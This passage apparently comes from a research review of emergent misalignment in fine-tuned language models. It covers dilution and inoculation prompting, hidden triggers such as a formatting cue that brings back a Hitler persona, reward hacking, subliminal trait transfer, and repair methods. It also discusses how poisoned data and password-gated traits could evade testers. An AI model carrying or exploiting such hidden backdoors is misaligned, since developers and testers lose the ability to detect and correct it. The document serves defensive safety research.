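This matters because a cue usually makes a prompt longer. The objection doesn't apply to the fishing trip, which replaces a road trip, but the coding prompt adds several lines. The original GPT-4o's clean result under that prompt doesn't rule out an effect of length, because fine-tuning could make a model sensitive to length.

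Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, ran a better control. Both had co-written the 2025 study in favour of dilution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, mixed with 1,080 safe examples on general subjects. Then they put one sentence about the user's situation before each test question. In one version the sentence matched the subject of the bad advice, for instance by mentioning a change of passwords. In the other it had a similar form but described something everyday, such as sorting recipe cards. The misalignment rates were:

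| Bad advice in training | No added sentence | Everyday sentence | Sentence on the training subject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Security | 1.9% | 1.1% | 18.9% |
| Legal | 2.9% | 1.7% | 41.9% |
| Medical | 5.6% | 11.7% | 58.2% |

Extra words may have had some effect on the medical model, but the subject mattered far more in all three models. Some of these prompts could be read as requests for advice on the training subject, and bad advice in response to those would only be the narrow habit. When Mai and Kaczér excluded such prompts, the triggered rates were still 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%.

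They also tried the original datasets on the same small model. The poisonous recipes had much the same effect as before, with 5.4% misalignment on ordinary questions, 17.8% after a marine cue and 25.3% after a sentence about cooking. The diluted insecure code produced at most 2.5% misalignment, with or without the coding prompt. This result is weak evidence about the effect of dilution, because undiluted insecure code also hardly misaligned this model.

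They attribute this to a spurious correlation the model has learned. In the mixed data, the subject of the bad advice appears only with bad answers. Safe examples on other subjects teach the model to behave well in general, but never show it behaving well on that subject. Clarke and colleagues' image classifier had the same problem, since its clean pictures never contained the white patch. To test the explanation, Mai and Kaczér added situation sentences from the fine-tuning data to some of the safe examples, leaving the answers unchanged. The triggered rates fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%.

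### Good data afterwards

A developer who discovers misalignment after training can no longer dilute the data but can still train the model further. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary conversations. After 10,000, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about ten of the 2,400 collected across three training runs.

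The researchers point out that this is ten times the rate without the prompt, but both rates are very low, and in GPT-4o this remedy nearly worked. It did much better than dilution, even though insecure code made up a larger share of the fine-tuning data. The original insecure-code set has 6,000 examples, which is more than a third of this model's fine-tuning data, compared with a fifth in the mixture that left a triggered rate of 22.3%. Order therefore seems to matter a great deal. Poisoned data looks less dangerous when it comes before a long run of good training than when it is mixed in, although the two experiments were not designed for this comparison.

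Results for other models were less reassuring. GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions after 10,000 conversations, but the researchers describe its misalignment under the coding prompt as substantial. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed some triggered misalignment after about 43,000 conversations.

A similar split appeared in the models that learned reward hacking in Anthropic's production environments. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed their misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. No one had planted a trigger, but the safety training did not resemble the work in which the models had learned to cheat.

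### The teaching frame

The original insecure-code study found almost no broad misalignment when users in the training data asked for flawed code to teach a class. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data seven times, then put the eight evaluation questions inside a request for class materials. The average misalignment rate was 7.1%, compared with almost zero without the request. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way.

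In training, the users had asked for code with vulnerabilities, whereas the test request stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4.1 apparently responded to the general look of a teaching request rather than to the content of this one.

GPT-4o showed almost none of this, with a rate of 0.3% for the teaching request and 0.4% for a code template. The original conclusion, which was based on GPT-4o, therefore holds up reasonably well for that model but not for GPT-4.1.

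### When the inoculation prompt comes back

To inoculate GPT-4.1, the researchers trained it on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", repeating the run eight times. Several harmless system prompts later brought the misalignment back, including one that told the model to be maximally truth-seeking and one that called it direct and honest. A prompt that encouraged it to be politically incorrect had an especially strong effect. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code became misaligned under these prompts.

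The highest rate in this experiment was 31%. Results with the "malicious" prompt are harder to interpret because the prompt is also a direct request for malice, which a model that had learned nothing bad might obey.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used a nearly identical list of prompts to study GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular tastes. Misalignment transferred less from the inoculation prompt to related prompts when the training data also included self-reports.

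*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to confine bad behaviour behind an invented word, which users would be less likely to type by accident than an English sentence. After the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, three test prompts that did not contain the word still raised misalignment. The same prompts had no effect before the fine-tuning, with misalignment rates of 0% on questions like the training data and 2% on others, so the fine-tuning had created the sensitivity.

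### Ninety harmless answers

Dubiński and colleagues also inoculated a model against a deliberate backdoor, using the persona dataset described earlier. It contains 90 answers to personal questions, such as a favourite composer. No single answer is objectionable, but together they match Adolf Hitler's biography. Those 90 requests all include an unusual formatting instruction, which is absent from the 3,000 ordinary examples also in the dataset. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset behaves normally unless a request contains the instruction. When asked its name in that format, it claims to be Hitler 31% of the time.

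The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It worked in nine of ten training runs, and the researchers left the tenth out of their analysis. With no system prompt, four of the nine models never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time.

The rate rose to nearly 100% when the inoculation prompt was restored. The same prompt reduced the rate to zero in models trained without inoculation, so training under the prompt had reversed its effect, and ordinary obedience cannot explain the increase.

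The evidence for other triggers is more mixed. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" left some inoculated models at 0% and raised others to 90%, though their training differed only in random seed. But it also raised the rate in uninoculated models, from 31% to 69%, so inoculation did not cause all of this sensitivity.

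All these tests included the unusual format. Without it, the researchers saw nothing strange under any system prompt, so a tester would have to find two cues and use them together. If each cue appeared independently in one prompt in a thousand, both would appear in one in a million.

Broad misalignment changed much less than the persona did. With the format but no system prompt, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the uninoculated models. The inoculation prompt raised the inoculated models' rate to 13%. This increase is not very striking, since the uninoculated models' rate varied from 3% to 19% depending on the prompt.

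A second inoculation prompt, which asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might, leaked far less. Models trained with it never claimed to be Hitler when there was no system prompt, but did so 90% of the time when given the inoculation prompt. Removing "well-known" or "20th-century" from the prompt brought the rate back to zero, though some paraphrases that kept the full meaning still triggered the claim.

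A narrow trigger protects users because they are unlikely to hit it by accident, but testers are also likely to miss it. A developer who picks the prompt that leaks least may therefore be picking the one that hides the persona best. Even so, this second set of models gave misaligned answers up to 13% of the time under some prompts, including a few prompts that never made them claim to be Hitler.

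### What the triggers have in common

Part of this may be the fixed-prompt effect that Riché and Warncke call conditionalisation. In most of their set-ups, at least one trait weakened when they removed an irrelevant training prompt, such as a fact about Venus.

They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings. The wanted trait usually recovered, but in most set-ups much of the unwanted one did too. They still think that where inoculation works well, it acts mainly on the unwanted trait, with some of this cruder effect as well.

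Conditionalisation explains why a trait can disappear along with the training prompt and return with it. It may also explain why prompts with the opposite meaning work, since they share much of the original's form and vocabulary. It does less to explain the truth-seeking prompt, or the 20th-century prompt that stopped working when it lost one word. Dubiński and colleagues did not train comparison models under irrelevant prompts, so their results can't show how much of the triggering comes from the frame's meaning.

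Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* points out that inoculation does not fully specify the condition the model is meant to learn. If every bad example carries the same prompt and no example shows good behaviour under a similar one, the data do not show how far the trait should extend beyond that prompt.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* suggests that the internal state a prompt produces is a better guide than its wording to whether it will bring a trait back. Prompts were more likely to do so when that state was similar to the one the inoculation prompt produced, while similarity between the texts predicted this only partly. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that misalignment falls as prompts get farther from the training prompts in the model's internal representations. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters is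 still about adopting characters, so it may well produce a similar state, though this is a guess.

A developer who wrote the inoculation prompt could use this to rank other prompts by risk and test the closest ones. Someone who received the model from a stranger would not know which internal state to compare the prompts with.

Prompts that protect better during training may also be stronger triggers afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by Joseph Bejjani on a model with 1 billion parameters, in which the two effects were almost perfectly correlated. Some of that correlation could be ordinary instruction-following, because a prompt that strongly brings out a trait before training should still do so later.

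### Training on the model's own answers

If inoculation works by leaving the model less to learn, it should leak less when the prompt fully accounts for the training answers. Another model wrote the insecure code, so the data was off-policy, and GPT-4.1 would have been unlikely to produce some of it under any prompt. To get on-policy data, the researchers had a model write the answers under the inoculation prompt, then trained that same model on them.

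They did this with confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt told the model to get trivia wrong and to answer everything else truthfully and helpfully, so a misaligned answer to one of the eight questions violated the prompt. Training a model on an exact sample of its own output would change it very little, so they also dropped answers by an arbitrary rule, such as dropping any that contained a word beginning with "a".

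They ran similar tests with teaching requests for insecure code and bad security advice. The table gives the misalignment rates when the training frame was present or, for the teaching requests, closely imitated.

| Model and training data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
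| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for teaching | 3.3% | 1.3% |

On-policy data helped a lot in some cases and hardly at all in the Qwen trivia experiment, but a finer test makes Qwen look less exceptional. The researchers collected wrong answers from five models and sorted them into five sets by how improbable they were under the model before it was trained on them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, triggered misalignment rose from 0.2% with the most probable set to 8.7% with the fourth, then fell to 7.4% with the fifth. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.7% to 15.8% over the first four sets. As the account predicts, models tended to become more misaligned under the prompt when they had more to learn from the answers.

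The evidence that written reasoning helps is weaker than it first appears. DeepSeek-V3.1's triggered rate was 18.4% after training on Qwen's short wrong answers and 3.1% after training on Qwen's answers with the reasoning included. But training on the same answers with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%, so most of the improvement came from something else. One possible cause is length, since the short answers were limited to 8 words and the others had to have at least 20. For Qwen3-32B, training on reasoning left the rate at 17.0%, no better than before.

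Dubiński and colleagues use these results to explain why inoculation worked better at Anthropic, where it cut misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own answers, and its models also reasoned in writing. When Anthropic instead added the inoculation prompt to finished transcripts and fine-tuned on those, misalignment remained, especially on agent tasks. This is consistent with the explanation, but Dubiński and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning themselves. They also suspect that reward hacking is easier to excuse than insecure code or a Nazi persona.

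Poisoned data usually come from outside, so they will tend to be off-policy. That is the condition in which an inoculation prompt leaks most.

### Three claims about adversaries

These experiments support some claims about adversaries much better than others. The best supported is that a developer's own remedy can hide poison already in the data. Dubiński and colleagues tested this fairly directly, using flawed data in place of poison. Dilution hid the misalignment in models from three families, counting Mai and Kaczér's replication. Inoculation hid it in GPT-4.1, while later training hid very little in GPT-4o because it removed nearly all the misalignment.

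This would be more useful to an attacker who can choose the cue. Under dilution, the attacker chooses the subject or format of the bad examples, which becomes the trigger, but under inoculation the developer writes the frame. In the persona experiment, the attacker's formatting trigger mostly stopped working on its own, so the attacker would also have had to guess a suitable system prompt and be able to supply it. The smallest share of insecure code with a reported effect was 5%, far more than someone who only publishes web pages could expect to control.

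A different claim is that an attacker could write the hiding frame and add it to the training data. Researchers have tested this mechanism in experiments such as the triggered insecure code and Saxena's tagged medical advice, both described earlier, because a model learns the same thing from a framed dataset whoever wrote the frame. Mai and Kaczér warn that knowing which cues work could help an adversary design fine-tuning data whose effects stay hidden.

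But none of these experiments tested a complete attack of this kind. OpenAI agreed to switch off the safety filters on its fine-tuning service for Dubiński and colleagues, so their results do not show that such data would pass the filters. They also knew every cue and could repeat a failed run. An attacker with one attempt and no way to inspect the model would face the same variation between runs that left some persona models at 0% and others at 90%.

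A frame might also keep later safety training from generalising. *Generalization Hacking* did not test this directly, because the training in its related experiment rewarded harmful compliance.

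## Attempts to stop the frame from acting as a trigger

An inoculated model can behave well until something like its training prompt reappears. In 2026, researchers tested three ways to fix this. Consistency training teaches a finished model to answer the same way with and without the prompt. Stratified inoculation changes which training examples get the prompt. Inoculation adapters replace the prompt with added weights, which the developer removes before release. In all three projects, the researchers knew the unwanted trait from the start.

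A model can pass the tests after such a repair even if the repair only made the trigger harder to find. In that case, the trained model shows the trait no more often than the original model in the contexts someone thought to test, but more often in some others. If the repair had removed the disposition, the trained model would show the trait no more often than the original in any context.

*Inoculation Adapters* proposes a way to measure how strong a backdoor is under a given prompt. If P is the suspect prompt and N a neutral one, the strength is

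[T(M, P) − T(M, N)] − [T(M₀, P) − T(M₀, N)].

The second bracket takes out the part due to ordinary obedience.

### Training the model to ignore the prompt

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, began with three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on bad advice about extreme sports, money or medicine, using an inoculation prompt that described the bad habit and told the model to be helpful and harmless on other subjects. Without a system prompt, the models trained on sports advice gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight general questions used in earlier studies. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, 28.9% to 40.4% of the answers were misaligned. Obedience to the prompt cannot explain this, because it asked for good behaviour outside sports.

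For the repair, they collected 200 answers from the inoculated model with no system prompt. They then put the inoculation prompt in front of the same questions and trained the model, in one pass, to give the answers it had given before. If x is a question, s the inoculation prompt and y the model's own answer to x without s, the training minimises the average of

−log π(y | x, s),

where π is the probability the model gives to the answer. Unlike in ordinary safety training, every training prompt contains the trigger.

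Misalignment under the restored prompt fell by 96% to 100% in the sports models, and to an average of 2% or less for each kind of advice. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced misalignment only partly, so extra training alone does not explain the result. In another version, the researchers dropped answers that scored badly for alignment or coherence, and the remaining pairs, about 126, worked about as well.

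The repair also worked on prompts not used in its training. The researchers tried 17, including rewordings of the inoculation prompt and indirect cues, such as one telling the model to talk to a friend as a sports professional and skip the warnings. Rewordings and indirect cues produced at most 3% misaligned answers from the sports models. The medical and financial models stayed at or below 4% and 2%, respectively, under every prompt except the strongest "malicious, evil" one. Some of the misaligned answers to that prompt may be obedience, since it asks for malice. These figures are averages over the three base models, with 160 answers per model for each prompt, so a model that gave no misaligned answers could still have a true rate of almost 2%.

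Other experiments by the same group had mixed results on how far consistency training generalises. They taught Gemma-3-27B to ignore biographical facts about Hitler in its prompt, which can otherwise lead a model to take on his identity. The model then stopped adopting any of 44 personas, 43 of which were not used in the training. But when they trained the same model to stay calm after users repeatedly rejected its answers, the effect on persona prompts depended on how the prompt was ordered. Its average alignment score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when facts about notorious people came before the question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after it. Testing only one order would therefore have given a misleading picture of the training's effect.

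Gautam and Shah describe inoculation as moving bad behaviour into a particular context, and consistency training as copying the good behaviour back over it. Results on the 17 prompts support this description for prompts related to the inoculation prompt. They do not show whether the disposition is gone or remains but needs a less closely related cue, because the researchers chose most of the 17 for their connection to a prompt they already knew.

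This method looks most useful when the developer's own inoculation has hidden someone else's poison. The developer wrote the inoculation prompt, so they can train against it without knowing what the poison does. The method would be less reliable if the attacker had also added a trigger. The inoculated Hitler persona, for example, usually needed both the inoculation prompt and the attacker's formatting instruction. Training pairs without that formatting might not stop the two together from triggering the persona, but nobody has tested this. For a backdoor unrelated to inoculation, the developer would have to know or guess the trigger before building any pairs.

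The method also assumes that the model's answers without the prompt are good. Gautam and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani showing that consistency training can entrench a model's existing misalignment. If a planted bias shows up faintly in ordinary answers, training the model to give those answers in more contexts would spread the bias.

### Showing the model where the trait stops

The Center on Long-Term Risk designed stratified inoculation to work earlier, by adding training examples that ordinary inoculation lacks. In these examples, the model behaves well under prompts similar to the inoculation prompt. They also show the wanted trait without the inoculation prompt itself.

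The developer first picks out a small set of examples that almost certainly lack the unwanted trait. These clean examples get varied prompts that do not ask for the trait. Some are neutral, some state an unrelated fact, some ask for the opposite behaviour, and some tell the model to reject the inoculation prompt. All other examples, including doubtful ones, get the inoculation prompt. The developer then repeats the clean examples to give them more weight. In the main experiments, about 250 clean examples appeared roughly five times each and filled a quarter of the 5,000 training slots.

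The researchers tried this on six pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and trained each version three times. In one pair, the model was meant to learn French from answers written almost entirely in capitals. They used six kinds of test prompt to measure leakage, meaning how much of the unwanted trait appears under prompts that do not ask for it. The test prompts included negations of the inoculation prompt and harmless prompts that shared its keywords, structure or subject. The table gives average trait scores from 0 to 100, not the percentage of bad answers.

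| Unwanted trait | Leakage, ordinary inoculation | Leakage, stratified | Leakage, all-clean data | Wanted trait, ordinary inoculation | Wanted trait, stratified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flattery | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
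| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

Leakage fell in every case, and the wanted trait usually became stronger, though the gains for flattery and sports advice were too small to be sure of. In the financial advice case, however, the model used less of the technical vocabulary it was meant to learn and still leaked far more than a model trained only on clean data. An earlier account of five of the six cases reported that leakage fell to the clean-data level, but the fuller results do not support this.

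Broad misalignment under a standard assistant prompt also fell compared with ordinary inoculation, from 28.5% to 12.6% for financial advice, from 29.3% to 10.6% for medical advice, and from 11.0% to 2.1% for sports. The financial figure is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers counted only coherent answers, which excluded nearly two thirds of that model's output.

Varying the prompts and repeating the clean examples both seem to matter. Without repetition, giving the clean examples a single neutral prompt barely changed leakage of capital letters (28.9, against 31.4 with ordinary inoculation), while varied prompts cut it to 9.8. But for poetic style, even varied prompts left leakage slightly higher than ordinary inoculation did until the researchers also repeated the clean examples.

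Stratified inoculation does little harm to general ability. Models trained this way did better on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than models fine-tuned on the same source data without any inoculation, although they had also seen the clean examples more often. The main difficulty is finding clean examples that show the wanted trait. When the clean answers in the French experiment were in ordinary English, the model produced hardly any French.

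The Center on Long-Term Risk says this method narrows the trigger. It doesn't try to remove the disposition. In the French experiment, the model scored 90.6 for capital letters under the exact inoculation prompt, but 14.0 when other prompts asked for capitals in different words. A tester who correctly guessed the trait and asked for it could easily have missed the trigger.

The researchers tried two ways to limit how much of the trait remains under the inoculation prompt. First, they also paired the prompt with some clean answers. The trait then weakened under that prompt roughly in proportion to the share of clean answers, but much of it remained even when half the answers were clean. Second, they tried to make the trait depend on a password as well as the prompt. The model trained on capital letters scored 87.2 with the correct password and at most 6.6 with a missing, wrong or altered one.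 The password was less effective at restricting flattery, which scored 75.1 with the correct password and up to 39.6 without it.

A developer could make this a practical safeguard by deleting the password from users' messages before they reach the model. But an attacker would also want a trait that appears only with a secret password, and ordinary testing would almost never find it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* reports that its invented word confined bad behaviour less precisely. Negating the prompt, or replacing the word with English synonyms, often still brought out the behaviour, though how strongly varied widely between training runs.

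The weak point of stratified inoculation against a deliberate attacker is the choice of clean examples. The researchers replaced some clean answers with contaminated ones to imitate filtering mistakes. Replacing 5% of the 250 clean examples, or about a dozen, raised average leakage from 22.4 to 29.7. Replacing half of them raised it to 58.9, above the average of about 53 for ordinary inoculation. Mistakenly inoculating clean examples did almost no harm, so inoculating doubtful examples is the safer choice.

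Those mistakes were random, but an attacker could write examples to look clean. The harmless facts about Hitler or the ordinary workplace advice described earlier would probably pass as clean, because no single answer shows the trait. Stratified inoculation would then train the model on them several times under ordinary prompts. This might at least make the trait show up in ordinary tests, but it would also strengthen the poison's effect.

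A developer who mainly fears poisoning could throw away the doubtful data. Models trained only on the 250 clean examples, repeated to match the full length of training, kept 91% of the wanted trait on a normalised scale, compared with 97% under stratified inoculation, and leaked less than half as much. But this approach overtrained the models. Almost half of the financial model's answers were too garbled to score, so its low leakage is little evidence that it was safe.

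### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

With both of these methods, a piece of text stays linked to the trait, at least during part of the training. Inoculation adapters avoid the link by supplying the trait through weights. The developer trains a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait, then attaches it to the original model and freezes it. A new adapter then learns from the mixed data. If W stands for the original weights, U for the frozen adapter and V for the new one, the model in training uses

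W + U + V,

and only V can change. The released model is W + V. Since U already produces the unwanted trait, V should have little reason to learn it, just as a good inoculation prompt leaves the model less to learn. Users cannot type U into a prompt, so they should have no way to restore the training context.

In one experiment, the wanted trait was answering in French, and the mixed data were dangerous sports advice translated into French. The researchers trained the frozen adapter on 5,000 general conversations that another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned. The conversations were unrelated to sports, but in six setups adapters trained this way worked about as well as ones trained on answers to the same questions as the mixed data. A developer therefore doesn't need to match the subject of the poisoned data, as long as the adapter is trained on the right kind of trait.

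*Inoculation Adapters* compares the method with ordinary inoculation and three other ways of controlling what a model learns. Preventative steering pushes the model towards the unwanted trait during training by adding a fixed vector to its activations, and removes the vector afterwards. Concept ablation deletes the directions that represent the trait from the activations during training. KL regularisation applies the KL penalty described earlier to the model's answers on neutral data.

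Across nine setups and five model families, the plain adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted one than ordinary inoculation or preventative steering did. Concept ablation and KL regularisation did worse on average than the best of the other methods. Results varied a lot between setups, and the confidence intervals for the averages are so wide that the size of any advantage is unclear. The comparison also put the adapters at a disadvantage, because the researchers trained one adapter per setup but reported the best of several attempts for KL regularisation and, in four setups, for inoculation and steering.

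The adapter had a clearer advantage with traits that a prompt could hardly produce. In one setup, every training answer was in French, encoded with a cipher that shifted each letter. The original model could not write in the cipher when asked, so an inoculation prompt had little effect and the model began to learn the cipher. With an adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though that training contained no unencoded French.

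In three of the nine setups, the researchers searched for "surprising backdoors", prompts that bring out the trait without asking for it. They tried negations of the inoculation prompt and harmless prompts that shared its structure, keywords or subject. Models trained with ordinary inoculation showed the trait under such prompts. The plain adapter added no backdoor in any of the three setups. In a further test on poetic style, the adapter may have slightly raised the trait under prompts about creative writing, which had already made the original model more poetic.

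The researchers also built two gated versions, which learn during training when to weaken the frozen adapter. These kept more of the wanted trait, but some of the backdoors came back, probably because the new adapter has to account for more of the bad answers when a gate weakens the frozen one. The simpler version had weak backdoors in one setup. The other version, which also weakens the new adapter whenever the frozen one is strong, had clear backdoors in two of the three setups. All of these backdoors were much weaker than the ones ordinary inoculation produced.

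Handwritten prompts might miss a new kind of trigger, so the researchers also ran an automated search in two of the setups. An AI auditor held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of four models, including one inoculated in the ordinary way and two trained with adapters. The researchers pooled the 50 worst prompts from each model and tested every model on the full pool. Misalignment was not significantly higher in the adapter-trained models than in the original model.

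They call this weak evidence, which seems right. The auditor had a description of the unwanted trait and of the training subject, so it was not looking for an unknown flaw. The search also kept only user messages, while many of the cues that revive an inoculated trait are system prompts. The search would almost certainly have missed a password like the one described above.

There is still better reason to think that adapters remove part of the disposition than that the other two methods do, because the released model lacks the component the trait might have come to depend on. In a control experiment, however, a frozen adapter trained on an unrelated trait also somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted traits, while one with random weights did almost nothing. V may therefore learn some things that work only alongside U, the same kind of dependence that *Conditionalization confounds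 inoculation prompting results* describes for fixed prompts. Ordinary users would then be unable to elicit what remains of the disposition, though an insider who had kept a copy of U perhaps could. No one appears to have tested this by putting U back.

Direct requests could still bring out the unwanted trait after training with an adapter. They could also do so, though less strongly, after training on safe data alone, so the researchers suspect that fine-tuning itself weakens a model's refusals. Such a model may be easier to misuse without having a backdoor as the formula above defines it.

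To use an adapter against an attacker, a developer would need examples of the trait the attacker is trying to plant. A developer could realistically get these for general malice, and one adapter could work for many datasets. Examples of a secret loyalty are much harder to get, for the same reason that it is hard to write an inoculation prompt against one. Adapters carrying the wrong trait gave much weaker protection. Like an inoculation prompt, the adapter also has to be in place while the model learns the trait.

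## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through unrelated data

Before choosing an inoculation prompt or adapter, a developer needs some idea of which trait the training data carries, but reading the data doesn't always reveal it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), the original study of subliminal learning, described how a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher's seemingly unrelated output.

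### Owls in the numbers

In the main experiment, the researchers told the teacher in a system prompt that it loved owls. They asked it to continue short sequences of numbers and threw out any answer that broke a strict format. They then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal.

Students whose teachers had a favourite animal or tree mentioned that favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). This control is needed because training on thousands of number lists might change a model's answers about animals for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference.

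Misalignment also passed from teacher to student this way. The teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and its students gave harmful answers even though the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Traits also passed through computer code.

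Cloud and colleagues considered whether their filters had missed references to the trait. They asked language models to classify the data, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether its behaviour changed, and read many examples themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait, although putting examples into a prompt usually did expose the political lean of Graham and colleagues' economics answers. Changing the student model gave better evidence. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. If the numbers had contained a hidden meaning about owls, another capable model should have been able to pick it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

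Nature published a revised version in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Its abstract loosens the requirement that the two models share the same base model, now also allowing "behaviourally matched" ones. The 2025 summary had called for safety tests that look deeper than behaviour, and the Nature abstract adds that testers may need to examine where models and training data came from.

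Sleeper agents and inoculated models are trained on data that contains the frame. In the owl experiment, the frame appears only in the teacher's prompt and is removed before the student's training begins. It still matters because the teacher's answers were generated under that prompt. Averaged over those answers, A, the prompt's contribution from the section on inoculation, is therefore a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the prompt has no effect on the numbers. Training without the prompt can fit this difference only by changing the student's weights, and one way to do that is to make the student more like a model that has the prompt. This fits the earlier finding that putting a prompt about owls back into the student's training stopped the transfer.

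### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the data are about. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case that makes the argument easier to follow.

Suppose that both models start with weights θ₀. The teacher learns a trait, which changes its weights to θ₀ + d. The student then tries to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input x. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on x changes when each weight changes. If d is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J d. When the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

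ηJᵀJ d.

The dot product with d tells us whether this change points towards the teacher:

d · (ηJᵀJ d) = η|J d|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher. It points at least partly towards the teacher unless J d = 0, which would mean learning the trait had left the teacher's output on x unchanged. If the teacher reached its new weights by a small gradient step on some task, then to a first approximation the student's step also improves the student at that task, even though the student was never trained on it.

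The argument needs the two models to start with the same weights. Suppose the student starts somewhere else, with its own sensitivity matrix K, and that its outputs on x already differed from the teacher's by g before the teacher learned anything. Its step is then

ηKᵀ(J d + g).

KᵀJ is not a matrix multiplied by its own transpose, so the student isn't guaranteed to move towards the teacher. The difference g has nothing to do with the trait, and between unrelated models it is likely to be much larger than J d. If the models have different architectures, their weights don't correspond to one another, so "towards the teacher" has no clear meaning. Traits might still pass between unrelated models, but this argument gives no reason to expect it.

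The theorem also covers only a single step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, which has little bearing on a long training run once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested training over many steps with a small handwritten-digit classifier much like one in the original study. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified real digits correctly 55% of the time on average, against 10% for guessing, with a range of 26% to 76% over 100 runs.

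At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that improved imitation with the direction that improved digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the alignment was positive in 78% of steps. When they removed the shared part from every step, the student imitated the teacher just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This suggests that a tiny alignment is enough to pass on the trait if it persists, at least in this small network. Removing the shared part requires knowing the trait. A defence that doesn't require this, a KL penalty that faded out during training, only lowered the accuracy to 49%.

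The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment. A teacher with a system prompt has exactly the same weights as the untrained student, so d is zero. The theorem applies directly to a fine-tuned teacher, such as the one trained on insecure code, but for a prompted teacher something else must explain how the prompt leads to a change in the student's weights.

### Competing explanations

An early proposed explanation was token entanglement. According to Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Zur and colleagues found that raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raises the probability of "087", and that putting "087" in a prompt can make the model favour owls. On this account, a teacher that loves owls would write certain numbers slightly more often, and a student trained on those numbers would become more likely to say "owl".

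*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trait still transferred after Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled numbers, which suggests that entanglement is not the whole explanation. Schrodi's group traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Ignoring those positions in training removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also cites a finding that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so the student must also be learning something about order or context.

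Divergence tokens explain where the signal is but not how it turns into a love of owls. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account. They start from an approximation that holds fairly well in real language models:

log π(r | p, s) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s).

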